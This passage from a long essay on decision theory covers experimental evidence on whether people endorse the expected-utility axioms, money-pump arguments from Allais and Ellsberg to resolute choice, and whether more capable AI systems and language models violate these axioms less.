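The two rows are nearly identical, so people were about as willing to change their choices to fit a rule that makes no sense as to fit the axiom. The 31% who revised in favour of independence may therefore have been keeping their answers consistent with a rule they had already accepted, which makes their revisions weak evidence that the axiom has any special authority for them.

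### Two attempts to check the result

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data one axiom at a time. The original analysis had counted every conflict separately, which gave more weight to subjects who broke many rules and to axioms with many questions. After correcting for this, they found clear evidence that people favoured the axiom over its opposite when revising in only two of the six cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. They found no such evidence for independence, either in the laboratory or online.

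They then ran a new experiment with 451 participants, registering their analysis in advance. The experiment tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives, not the axiom at issue in Allais's problem. They found the original effect again, but it was smaller. People who had accepted and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. Surprisingly, 51% of participants accepted the opposite rule, although it tells you to switch away from your favourite option when a third one disappears.

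Bayle and colleagues give two explanations for the results for independence. They say at one point that people reject the axiom as a norm, and later suggest that it is too complicated for people to recognize when they have broken it. These explanations have opposite implications, because someone who doesn't notice a violation hasn't decided to keep it. The similar results for dominance support the second explanation, while the experiments with explicit arguments support the first.

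Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's method overstated the axioms' appeal. Any sensible rule looks good next to absurd ones, and subjects who had turned down an axiom never got the chance to reject it again after seeing a violation. In the experiment reported in the latest version of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026), they dropped the absurd rules and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Every subject reviewed every choice, whether or not it broke an axiom. The main results come from 237 subjects in Bonn. The axioms were dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a form of consistency under which lotteries with the same odds must be interchangeable.

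The study counts a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the subject ended up doing neither. About a quarter of the subjects' responses to the four axioms fell into one of these two groups, and 70% of those were intentional. More than half of the subjects could not be put in a single group, because they fell into different groups for different axioms or gave answers with no clear interpretation.

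| Axiom | Intentional share of clear violations | The same, counting only people who first endorsed the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

The right-hand column counts only people who endorsed an axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. Only branch independence still has more intentional violations than mistakes there, and that difference could be due to chance. Leaving out people who never liked an axiom is hard to justify when the question is whether people accept it. But in the left-hand column, a person who ignored the choice assistant at the start, broke the axiom and then changed nothing counts as an intentional violator, even if they never understood the axiom. Subjects changed their minds about the axiom in only 29% of the intentional cases.

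One of the dominance questions shows why a violation might nevertheless have a reason behind it. The computer drew a number from 1 to 100, and the columns give the chance of each range:

| Lottery | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30, but the first has better odds because its chance of €9 is 42%, compared with 38% for the second. If the outcome falls in the last column, however, a person who chose the first gets nothing and knows that the second would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid that regret may knowingly choose the second.

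Just over half of the subjects violated dominance at least once in this and a similar question. When Herweg and colleagues showed the same lotteries to 112 other people as plain lists of prizes and odds, none of them violated it. The lists made it easier to see which lottery was better, but they also hid the comparisons that could cause regret, so either mistakes or regret could explain the violations. The display made little difference for branch independence, where 86% of the clear violations were intentional with plain lists too. This is the most direct recent evidence on the principle behind Allais's original questions, and it favours Allais, though the doubt about people who changed nothing remains.

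### Ability and complexity

If violations of independence were errors of reasoning, we should expect people who reason better to correct them more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants answered ten questions in which a tempting first answer is wrong, a format that psychologists call a cognitive reflection test. When independence conflicted with their choices, they responded differently depending on their scores:

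| Score on the test | Dropped the axiom | Changed choices to fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Below average | 17% | 36% |
| Above average | 30% | 27% |

The low scorers were twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom, while the high scorers were about equally likely to do either. Higher scorers were slightly more likely to accept independence at the start, but this link disappeared once Nielsen and Rehbeck controlled for how well people understood the instructions. Those who dropped the axiom took 41 seconds before their first click, compared with 28 seconds for those who changed their choices.

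This fits poorly with the idea that violators haven't thought hard enough. It also differs from Stanovich and West's findings on many other reasoning problems, where people with higher ability gave the standard answer more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that these are only correlations with several possible explanations. For example, the slower participants may have been confused. The comparison also covers only how people handle a conflict, not how often they violate the axiom.

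In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea had people value lotteries and riskless counterparts that he called mirrors. A lottery might pay the contents of one box chosen at random from 100, some of which contained money. Its mirror paid the average of the same 100 boxes for certain. A mirror carries no risk, so valuing it takes only arithmetic. Yet people valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries, overvaluing them when few boxes held money and undervaluing them when many did. Oprea concluded that the distortions prospect theory describes come mostly from the difficulty of adding things up, so there is little reason to respect them as preferences.

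If Oprea is right, the case for treating the violations as errors is much stronger, because a distortion that appears without any risk cannot express a reasonable attitude to risk. The main doubt is whether people understood that the mirrors were riskless. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu pointed out in 2025 that about three quarters of Oprea's participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, typical valuations of the mirrors were close to correct, while valuations of the lotteries still showed the usual pattern.

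Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested this on the Allais pattern itself, in its common-ratio form. Their experiments included more than 4,000 people, and Nielsen was one of the authors. A typical set of choices looked like this:

| Task | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, with a certain prize | $23 for certain | 80% chance of $30 |
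| Risky, with both chances cut to a fifth | 20% chance of $23 | 16% chance of $30 |
| Riskless version of the first task | $23 | 0.8 × $30 |
| Riskless version of the second task | 0.2 × $23 | 0.2 × 0.8 × $30 |

In the risky tasks, people took the safer option 74% of the time when it was certain, and 15 percentage points less often when it was not. In the riskless tasks, the right-hand option pays more ($24 against $23, and $4.80 against $4.60), yet some people showed the same pattern of errors. When Bernheim and colleagues made it clearer that these tasks involved no risk, or looked only at people who had understood this, the pattern shrank sharply. It remained strong in the risky tasks, so difficult arithmetic cannot explain most of the pattern there.

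Bernheim and colleagues also had people write down the odds and prizes of the risky options before choosing, to check whether they had misread them. People made errors in 11% of these tasks. The Allais pattern was stronger when they wrote everything down correctly, with a gap of 15 points between the two kinds of risky task, compared with 8 points when they made an error. Bernheim and colleagues do not conclude that the pattern is rational, because the check missed many wrong choices in the riskless tasks, where a right answer exists, and may have missed errors in the risky tasks too.

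Lack of confidence was no better as a sign of error. If anything, people with doubts were less likely to show the pattern. When Bernheim and colleagues asked what the doubts were about, many people said they were unsure whether the gamble would pay off, which is reasonable even after a perfect decision.

### What a person's endorsement can establish

Under Savage's test, a person has made a mistake if they understand independence, endorse it and then correct their choice to fit it. Some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects seem to have done this. One wrote that they had found the choices that violated the axiom hardest to make, and had switched them all back. The axiom helped such people make up their minds.

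Nothing follows from this about people who understand the axiom and reject it. Absurd rules were also popular among online participants, so accepting a rule in the abstract does not show that someone has understood it. Even people who understand a rule may not foresee all the cases it covers. When they discover an unwelcome case, they have reason to reconsider both the choice and the rule, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler have argued that neither always has to be revised.

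Nielsen and Rehbeck's data allow a rough version of Mongin's proposed test, which is to see what people choose once their choices agree with the rules they endorse. In the laboratory, subjects resolved 33 conflicts with independence by changing their choices to obey the axiom, and 15 by dropping the axiom. Among online participants with above-average test scores, the two outcomes were about equally common. On this measure, consistent people disagree about independence, and there is no reason to think that the abler ones agree with Savage. The measure is also biased towards the axiom, because it counts only people who had accepted independence at the start.

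However, the number of people who endorse or reject independence doesn't settle which side is right, because everyone on either side may have overlooked a good objection to their position. Reflection can show people that a violation conflicts with their own standards, but judging those standards requires an argument.

### When the odds are unknown

Nielsen and Rehbeck, Bayle and colleagues, Herweg and colleagues, and Bernheim and colleagues all told their subjects the probabilities, so their results do not apply to Ellsberg's urns, where some probabilities are unknown. There is less evidence on those choices, but Slovic and Tversky included Ellsberg's questions in their 1974 experiment, and violations persisted there too after people had read the arguments.

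The frequency of the Ellsberg pattern also depends on how one measures it. In a study published in 2012, Binmore, Lisa Stewart and Alex Voorhoeve varied the known odds until people were indifferent between a known and an unknown bet. They expected strong ambiguity aversion but found that it played only a secondary role. Most of their subjects' behaviour fitted the rule of treating the unknown colours as equally likely, which is compatible with expected utility.

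The best evidence that ambiguity aversion is an error comes from a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy. Besides an urn with a known mix of colours and one with an unknown mix, he offered an urn whose mix was decided by a lottery with known odds. The overall chance of winning with this urn was one half, the same as with the known urn, but people had to combine two stages of chance to work that out. Those who valued it the same as the known urn were nearly always indifferent to ambiguity, while those who valued it differently mostly were not. Perhaps people dislike unknown odds because they have trouble combining probabilities.

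Mohammed Abdellaoui, Peter Klibanoff and Laetitia Placido found a considerably weaker link in 2015, so difficulty combining probabilities is at most part of the explanation. It also probably doesn't explain the choices of the people Ellsberg consulted. Savage, Marschak and Dalkey could all work out a two-stage lottery, and they still preferred the urn with the known mix.

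## Does violating the axioms cost an agent anything?

People may stand by their violations of the axioms on reflection and still be worse off because of them. Omohundro's prediction about machines depends on such losses, and Yudkowsky used an example of one as his main argument against the usual answers to the Allais problem.

### Yudkowsky's two pennies

Yudkowsky's example uses the common-ratio form of the Allais paradox. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and you win nothing. Otherwise, at 12:05, he looks at a switch. If it is set to A, he pays you $24,000. If it is set to B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays you $27,000 unless it shows 34.

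Before noon, setting A gives you a 34% chance of $24,000 and setting B a 33% chance of $27,000. Suppose you have the usual preferences, so you prefer B at this stage but would rather have a certain $24,000 than a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000. The switch starts at A, and you pay a penny to move it to B. The die comes up 12. Setting A now guarantees you $24,000, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. You are two pennies poorer than if you had left it alone. If the die had ended the game, you would still have lost the first penny, so you are worse off whatever the die shows.

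An agent with circular preferences, such as Omohundro's driver, ends up where it started and can repeat the cycle. Yudkowsky can't repeat his trades with one die roll, so he needs a new lottery to collect another two pennies. But he can charge more than a penny each time, up to what each preference is worth to you.

The example assumes several things about you:

- You care only about the money and the odds, and not about regret, for instance.
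- Each preference is strong enough for you to pay a penny to satisfy it.
- Before noon, you ignore what you will want after the die lands.
- After it lands, you choose as if someone had offered you the two remaining options out of the blue. The 66% chance of nothing that you have just survived makes no difference.

The assumption that you ignore what you will want later is easy to drop. You know the rules, so you can work out that you will move the switch back to A if the game continues, which makes paying to move it to B pointless. You leave it at A and keep your pennies. However, you give up the 33% chance of $27,000, which you would rather have had, only because you can't trust yourself to leave the switch at B.

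### Choosing with and without foresight

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of making a series of choices. A short-sighted agent treats each choice as the only one it will face. A foresighted agent starts from the last choice, predicts what it will want then, and works backwards. A resolute agent starts by picking the plan it likes best, then carries it out even when it would have chosen differently without a plan.

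Only the short-sighted agent loses two pennies for nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson designed a stronger pump that also works on the foresighted agent. It changes Yudkowsky's game slightly. The switch starts at B, and you may move it to A for free after the die lands. Before noon, someone offers to weld the switch in place at B for a dollar.

1. If you refuse and the game continues, you will move the switch to A, because you prefer the certain $24,000.
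2. Refusing therefore amounts to choosing a 34% chance of $24,000.
3. Paying gets you a 33% chance of $27,000, minus a dollar.
4. If your preference for B before noon is worth more than a dollar to you, you pay.
5. But you could have had the same gamble for nothing by refusing the offer and leaving the switch alone.

However the dice land, you are a dollar poorer than if you had done nothing. Here foresight is what leads you to pay. The three kinds of agent fare as follows:

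| Agent | Switch starts at A | Switch starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Pays a penny for B, then a penny to go back to A | Refuses the weld, then moves to A for free |
| Foresighted | Stays at A and pays nothing | Pays a dollar for the weld |
| Resolute | Pays a penny for B and stays there | Refuses the weld and stays at B for free |

Foresighted agents can still be money-pumped on the usual definition, which counts an agent as pumped if it knows in advance what offers are coming and still pays for something it could have kept for free. *On The Independence Axiom*, a recent LessWrong post defending people who violate the axiom, originally described such agents as immune. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out the mistake in a comment. The post now includes a note accepting the correction and relies on resolute choice alone.

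### The premise that violators must reject

Gustafsson's money-pump argument for independence needs few assumptions. It doesn't require the agent to rank every pair of options or have transitive preferences. Its most disputed premise is decision-tree separability, which holds that what you can rationally choose at any point depends only on what you can still reach. After the die comes up 12, you face the same two options as someone who was offered them without a die roll, so under separability you should choose as that person would.

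*On The Independence Axiom* recounts the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 proof that an agent must satisfy independence if it satisfies separability and always carries out its plans. A person who wants to keep the Allais pattern must therefore either reject separability or sometimes abandon their plans. Abandoning plans leads to the losses described above, so the pattern's defenders reject separability.

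Machina argued in a 1989 article that arguments for independence based on separability assume what they are supposed to prove. People who violate independence think that the value of a prize in one branch of a gamble can depend on what was at stake in the others. Separability requires them to ignore those other branches once chance has ruled them out, which forces them to choose as if they accepted independence.

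In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright, a preference that violates the independence axiom. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss. She can answer that he has had his chance. If she had to ignore the earlier toss, she would have to keep tossing forever.

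The mother is clearly being reasonable. But a defender of expected utility can say that she satisfies independence after all, because Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail simply getting it. A similar reason is harder to find in Yudkowsky's game. At 12:01 you can have $24,000 for certain, and it isn't obvious why having just survived a 66% chance of nothing should make you want to gamble instead.

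The philosopher Edward McClennen gave a more practical defence in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent does better by its own standards than a foresighted one with the same preferences. When the switch starts at B, both get the gamble they wanted, but only the resolute agent keeps its dollar. Sticking to a plan that was best at the outset is no stranger than keeping any other commitment that has become inconvenient.

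Gustafsson replies by asking what the resolute agent prefers at 12:01, when it could move the switch to A:

- If it still prefers A, it is acting against its own preference. The plan has already done whatever good it could do.
- If adopting the plan made it prefer B, it escaped the pump by changing the preferences it was supposed to be defending.
- If the plan made it unable to touch the switch, then adopting the plan was an extra option, much like the weld. The original game did not include that option, and someone could charge for it.
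- If it cares about having stuck to the plan, it is giving weight to something that can no longer help it, like a person who finishes a bad meal because they have paid for it.

These replies make resolute choice look less attractive, but they don't refute Machina. They all depend on the premise that the agent's preferences at 12:01 should ignore how it got there, which he denies. The pump does show that people with the Allais pattern must either sometimes pay for what they could have had for free or let risks that are already over affect their choices.

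Resolute choice also has a drawback that Allais, who valued security, would have noticed. At 12:01 the resolute agent has to turn down a guaranteed $24,000. It gives up security in the same way whenever it is offered a guarantee partway through a gamble it has already planned for.

### One pump for both paradoxes

Gustafsson describes another money pump, which works on Allais's original questions and on Ellsberg's urn. Suppose a coin toss gives you Allais's option B on heads and C on tails. Overall, you have a 5% chance of 500 million francs, a 50% chance of 100 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Getting A on heads and D on tails gives you the same odds.

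Once the coin lands, you will want to exchange B for A, or C for D. Suppose a trader will charge you two francs for the exchange, but offers before the toss not to propose it if you pay him one franc. You foresee that if you refuse, you will end up with the package of A and D minus two francs. Keeping B and C gives you the same odds for one franc less, so you pay. Yet you could have kept B and C for free by turning down both offers.

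With Ellsberg's urn, the coin gives you bet II (which wins on black) on heads and bet III (which wins on red or yellow) on tails. Raiffa had already noticed that this package gives you an even chance of $100 whichever colour is drawn, as does a package of I and IV. But after the toss you will want to exchange II for I, or III for IV. If the exchange costs two cents, you will pay one cent beforehand to avoid having to make it. A person who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule also pays the one cent, because both packages guarantee an even chance whatever the mix of balls.

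To keep the cent, an ambiguity-averse person has to stick with bet II after the coin lands on heads, even though its chance of winning could now be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Before the toss, the coin protected that person from an unfavourable mix, and a resolute chooser still counts that protection after the toss, when it no longer exists. Kosoy and Appel deliberately built something similar into infra-Bayesianism, though it may seem artificial.

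### From irrational preferences to predictions about AI

Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and he assumes that if preferences would force you into a loss in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. A forecaster can't assume this, since an AI may never face that situation.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the argument as a prediction about AI. The first premise is that an agent that violates any of the four axioms can be led through trades to a guaranteed loss, so avoiding exploitation requires maximizing expected utility. The second is that an AI as capable as people will avoid exploitation. If both premises are true, such an AI will behave as if it were maximizing expected utility.

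The premise about the axioms fails for continuity. Consider an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and would pay the same penny if the risk were 1%, 0.1% or any smaller probability above zero. This may be foolish, but the penny removes a risk, so the agent has no guaranteed loss. Bales notes that theorists have good models of agents that violate continuity, and that a forecaster could also assume continuity for simplicity. The failure doesn't help people who give the usual answers to Allais and Ellsberg, because those answers violate independence, and Bales accepts that there is a money pump against agents that do so.

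Bales also doubts that capable AI will avoid all exploitation. Companies compete, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose that on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although each member's preferences are consistent. Presumably boards keep voting this way because hardly anyone exploits these circular preferences, or because the advantages of voting outweigh the losses.

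An exploitable AI likewise loses money only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them and can offer the right trades. Removing every violation also has drawbacks. Developers could instead use that effort to teach the system about financial markets, which would protect it from better-informed traders. Satisfying the axioms in every situation takes a lot of computation. And an AI that builds its own successor may not want it to be more consistent. If the AI has circular preferences, a consistent successor must lack at least one of them, and may use resources to get something its builder likes less.

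Even if the conclusion were true, we could predict little about an agent's behavior from it alone. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple again. An agent that most wants a banana now, a carrot next and an apple after that would make these trades while maximizing expected utility, even though they look like a textbook money pump. An AI whose utility depends on what it might have won could likewise choose A and D in Allais's problem. Predicting that it won't requires knowing something about its goals, for example that it cares only about how much money it ends up with.

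Bales accepts a weaker claim, that the pressure to make AI competent will probably bring it closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations it meets often or where someone is likely to exploit it.

### What the theorems prove

Many writers on AI risk have cited theorems as proof that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will lose out. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) examines the theorems they cite and finds that none shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect the axioms to maximization but don't address losses. The theorems about "Dutch books", sets of bets that together guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

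Showing that violating the axioms leads to losses requires money-pump arguments, and one can reject their premises. Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose you can't rank a Fabergé egg against your long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to or subtracted from either one. You might trade the egg for the album, then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, and end up a dollar poorer. You can avoid this by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Since you turned down the egg, you refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Following this policy never requires you to act against a preference, because you don't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

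Gustafsson had already considered a policy of sticking to a plan unless you prefer to depart from it. He objects that once the egg is gone, you have no reason to refuse the cheaper version just because you could have had the egg. This objection again relies on separability. But it is weaker here than against the Allais pattern, because a resolute agent at 12:01 may have to act against a preference, while Thornley's agent does not.

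Some readers also replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, because the phrase can cover any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of loss must be consistent in some way. Others said that the policy fills in the missing preferences as it goes along. After refusing the egg minus a dollar, the agent behaves as if it ranked the album higher. This is a fair point about the agent's long-run behaviour, but the ranking depends on which offers came first, so an observer could not have predicted it from a utility function that the agent had at the start.

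Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms depend on completeness. His argument for the full independence axiom, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem uses, does depend on it, but the money pumps for Allais's and Ellsberg's choosers don't, because those choosers have definite preferences, such as A over B and D over C. Thornley's criticism therefore weakens the case that AI will maximize expected utility, but not the case that people who give the usual answers can be money-pumped.

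### Repeated bets

An agent might also come close to maximizing expected utility even if no one exploits it. Stuart Armstrong argued for this in *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009), which replaces the axiom with two milder conditions. The agent doesn't take risks for their own sake, and it values a gamble nearly as highly as getting the gamble's average result for certain if almost all the results fall close to that average.

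Suppose each of many unrelated bets adds 3 to the agent's utility or takes away 2, with equal chances:

| Number of bets | Average total | Standard deviation of the total | Standard deviation ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.05 |

The average total grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that average, grows only with the square root of the number. A very cautious agent might refuse a single bet. But if it expects 10,000 bets and considers them together, it is almost certain to gain about 5,000 by accepting them all. Refusing many would only reduce that gain, so with enough bets the agent must accept nearly all of them, as an expected-utility maximizer would.

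The result depends on the bets being unrelated. If all 10,000 depend on the same coin toss, the standard deviation is still five times the average, and the agent has as much reason for caution as with one bet. For the same reason, the argument applies only partly to ambiguity aversion. If someone bets on black 10,000 times from the same urn, the luck of individual draws averages out, but the unknown mix of balls affects every bet.

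*On The Independence Axiom* raises a different objection, that gains and losses of wealth often multiply instead of adding up. Take a bet that raises your wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%, with equal chances. On average it makes you 5% richer, but one win and one loss leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 90% of what you had, so if you keep playing you will almost certainly lose nearly everything. The post treats such cases as a reason to abandon expected utility. But an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth refuses this bet, even if it is offered only once, without violating independence. Compounding does limit Armstrong's argument, which assumes that gains and losses add up.

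### Whether losses give an agent a reason to change

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has asked whether money pumps give inconsistent agents a reason to reform, as they are supposed to. Someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion might pay a penny to exchange a mushroom slice for pineapple, then exchange the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom. They end up with mushroom again and a penny less, but by their own standards every exchange was an improvement. Grace asks why they should count the lost penny and not the improvements. If they can value the same result in conflicting ways, they could justify becoming less consistent as easily as more. Grace has the impression that people do become more coherent over time, but she wanted an explanation, particularly one that would also apply to AI.

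The puzzle is less serious for someone with the Allais pattern, whose preferences at any one moment need not be circular. Before noon, this person would rather have the gamble at setting B for free than pay a dollar for it. That gives them a reason to change something, but it doesn't determine what, because any of three changes would save the dollar. They could start preferring A at both stages or B at both stages, either of which would satisfy independence, or they could keep the pattern and learn to follow their plans.

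### Losses in practice

In practice, few people seem to lose money this way. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) reviewed the research literature for evidence that inconsistent choices have material costs. Among 107 articles on money pumps and circular preferences, it found no case of a person being exploited repeatedly. It also found 1,036 articles on preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another, as Yudkowsky's Las Vegas gambler did. Only four tested whether the reversals cost people anything. In one experiment, researchers traded against the participants' reversals, and the reversal rate fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. In another, the number of reversals fell from 55 to one after three transactions.

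The three psychologists then asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of inconsistency that had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one worth a closer look. They also cite a 2011 study by Berg, Eckel and Johnson of more than 800 people, in which those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average than those who did neither, even after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to risk.

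Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that finding no evidence of costs does not show that there are none. Most of the researchers had never looked for any. The searches also did not cover the independence axiom, since the condition that Arkes and colleagues call independence is the rule about irrelevant alternatives. The trading experiments support Omohundro's position as well as theirs. People lost little because they stopped reversing their preferences once somebody exploited them, and Omohundro expected that kind of pressure to work on machines.

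In Yudkowsky's game, inconsistency also costs an agent little compared with ordinary caution. A 33-in-34 chance of $27,000 is worth about $26,200 on average, so a trader who buys it from you for $24,000 gains an average of about $2,200. A sufficiently cautious expected-utility maximizer would accept the same deal, so an agent can satisfy every axiom and still be very profitable to trade with. Bales similarly points out that fraud, threats and superior information work on consistent agents too.

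An adversary might do more damage to an AI than to a person. Bales mentions that someone with access to a system's code might be able to exploit it more easily. They could privately test millions of offers on one copy, then use the best ones against every other copy. A system that keeps no memory of earlier trades also wouldn't learn from bad ones, as people in the experiments did after a few. This gives developers a reason to remove the violations that an attacker could profit from, but less reason to remove the rest. An attacker with that much access could probably also find false information that the system would believe.

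A machine that can modify itself could avoid the losses and still violate the axioms. If it has the Allais pattern and foresees paying to have the switch welded, it could make itself a maximizer, as Omohundro expects. It could also rewrite itself to carry out its plans, which would have the same effect as the weld, for free, and leave its original preferences about the gambles unchanged. Gustafsson objects that someone could charge for this extra option, but that matters less here because a machine that controls its own code doesn't need to buy the option from anyone. *On The Independence Axiom* quotes Garrabrant's view that every argument for utility he knows of depends on the assumption that an agent, after observing something, stops caring about the worlds where it would have observed something else. A machine could be built, or could rebuild itself, to keep caring about those worlds.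 The threat of exploitation gives it a reason to stop losing money, but no reason to do so by becoming a maximizer rather than by committing to its plans.

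## Do more capable AI systems violate the axioms less?

In 2007, Omohundro predicted that advanced machines would avoid the violations humans commit, but nobody could test this at the time. Researchers can now ask language models, AI systems trained to predict text, the same questions that Allais and Ellsberg asked people. They can give a model a textbook problem, which was probably in its training data, or new gambles with different numbers and wording. They can also observe what it does during a long task.

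When a prompt states the odds as numbers, the reasoning models of 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often come close to choosing whatever pays most on average. When some of the odds are unknown, most of the models tested prefer bets with known odds, as Ellsberg's colleagues did. There is plenty of evidence about the errors models make on long tasks, but very little about whether they violate the axioms in those tasks.

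### Textbook problems

A model that answers Allais's questions consistently may just be repeating a textbook answer. The models in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) solved most of the famous probability paradoxes almost perfectly, but did over 20% worse on average when the researchers disguised the same problems. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a game-show contestant does better by switching doors. When the researchers altered the puzzle so that the contestant should stay, several models still recommended switching.

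Memory could produce either answer to Allais's questions, because textbooks report both what most people choose and what expected utility requires.

A model can avoid a well-known mistake in judging probability and still make a less well-known one. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested models on the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. It also tested a less well-known requirement, that an estimate should move steadily in one direction as some quantity in the question increases.

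| Model | Conjunction fallacy | Estimate moves the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29% |

Opus, the largest of the three models, did no better than Haiku, the smallest, on the obscure requirement. The test covered rules for probabilities, not preferences, but its results are a reason to distrust any finding that rests on a well-known puzzle.

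Psychologists began giving such puzzles to language models early. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested GPT-3 on classic problems from cognitive psychology and found that small changes in wording could lead it far astray. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) put 16 classic questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, none of them a reasoning model. It asked each model every question 100 times. Six of the questions concern preferences, and they include Ellsberg's two urns. The table gives the share of answers that matched the usual human departure from the theory, for the four largest recent models in the study:

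| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known or unknown urn | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same outcomes described as gains or losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |

On the preference questions, these four were about 23 percentage points less likely than their predecessors to give the answer that the study counts as rational, but on ten questions about probability and evidence they were about 41 points more likely to do so. Size had a similar effect. Claude 3 Haiku gave mostly rational answers to three of the six preference questions, while the much larger Claude 3 Opus did so for none of them.

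This is the clearest evidence against a steady decline in violations, though it comes from only six preference questions and models that are now old. The study also defines a rational answer more narrowly than expected utility does. In the question about gains and losses, both versions offer the same final sums, so a maximizer could take the gamble both times or the sure amount both times, but the study counts only the sure amount as rational.

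### New gambles with stated odds

The best-known early result in the other direction is *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), by Yiting Chen and colleagues. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), they had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods at changing prices. They scored its choices on an index that reaches 1 when some utility function could explain all of them. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in each of four areas, including risk, and scored higher than people. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the test with newer models. GPT and DeepSeek models scored higher than people, but a Llama model scored lower than people on risk.

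But a model can score high on this index without maximizing *expected* utility. The index measures how consistently the model ranks the available budgets. A chooser following Buchak's rule also ranks them consistently, so it could score 1 and still show the Allais pattern.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, came closer to Allais's problem. They gave 20 models three pairs of gambles, with new numbers to make memorization less likely:

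| Riskier option | Average payoff | Safer option | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | $33 | 34% chance of $96 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,500 for certain | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | $0.70 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.80 |

The researchers also presented each pair as losses, in both orders, and with different instructions about explaining the answer. They asked every question ten times, gave the same gambles to 360 people, and compared all the choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher average payoff.

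The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of between 0.86 and 1 with the imaginary agent. The models that Ge and colleagues call conversational (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5. For people the correlation was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from maximization.

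A model that always chose the higher average payoff would satisfy the independence axiom, so it could never show the Allais pattern. However, Ge and colleagues did not ask the questions that would reveal the pattern. Their top pair is one of Kahneman and Tversky's two Allais questions with the prizes divided by 25, but they did not include the companion question, in which the smaller prize is certain. The $3,500 question also has no companion in which both chances shrink by the same factor.

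A low correlation does not prove a violation either, because a cautious utility maximizer may sensibly take the certain $3,500. The conversational models often changed their answers when the two options swapped places, while the reasoning models hardly ever did. Those changes are better evidence of inconsistency because no attitude to risk explains them.

Training seems to matter more than size. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 behaved like a conversational model, but one of the same size trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Larger models were usually closer to the payoff maximizer than smaller ones, but they were also closer to people.

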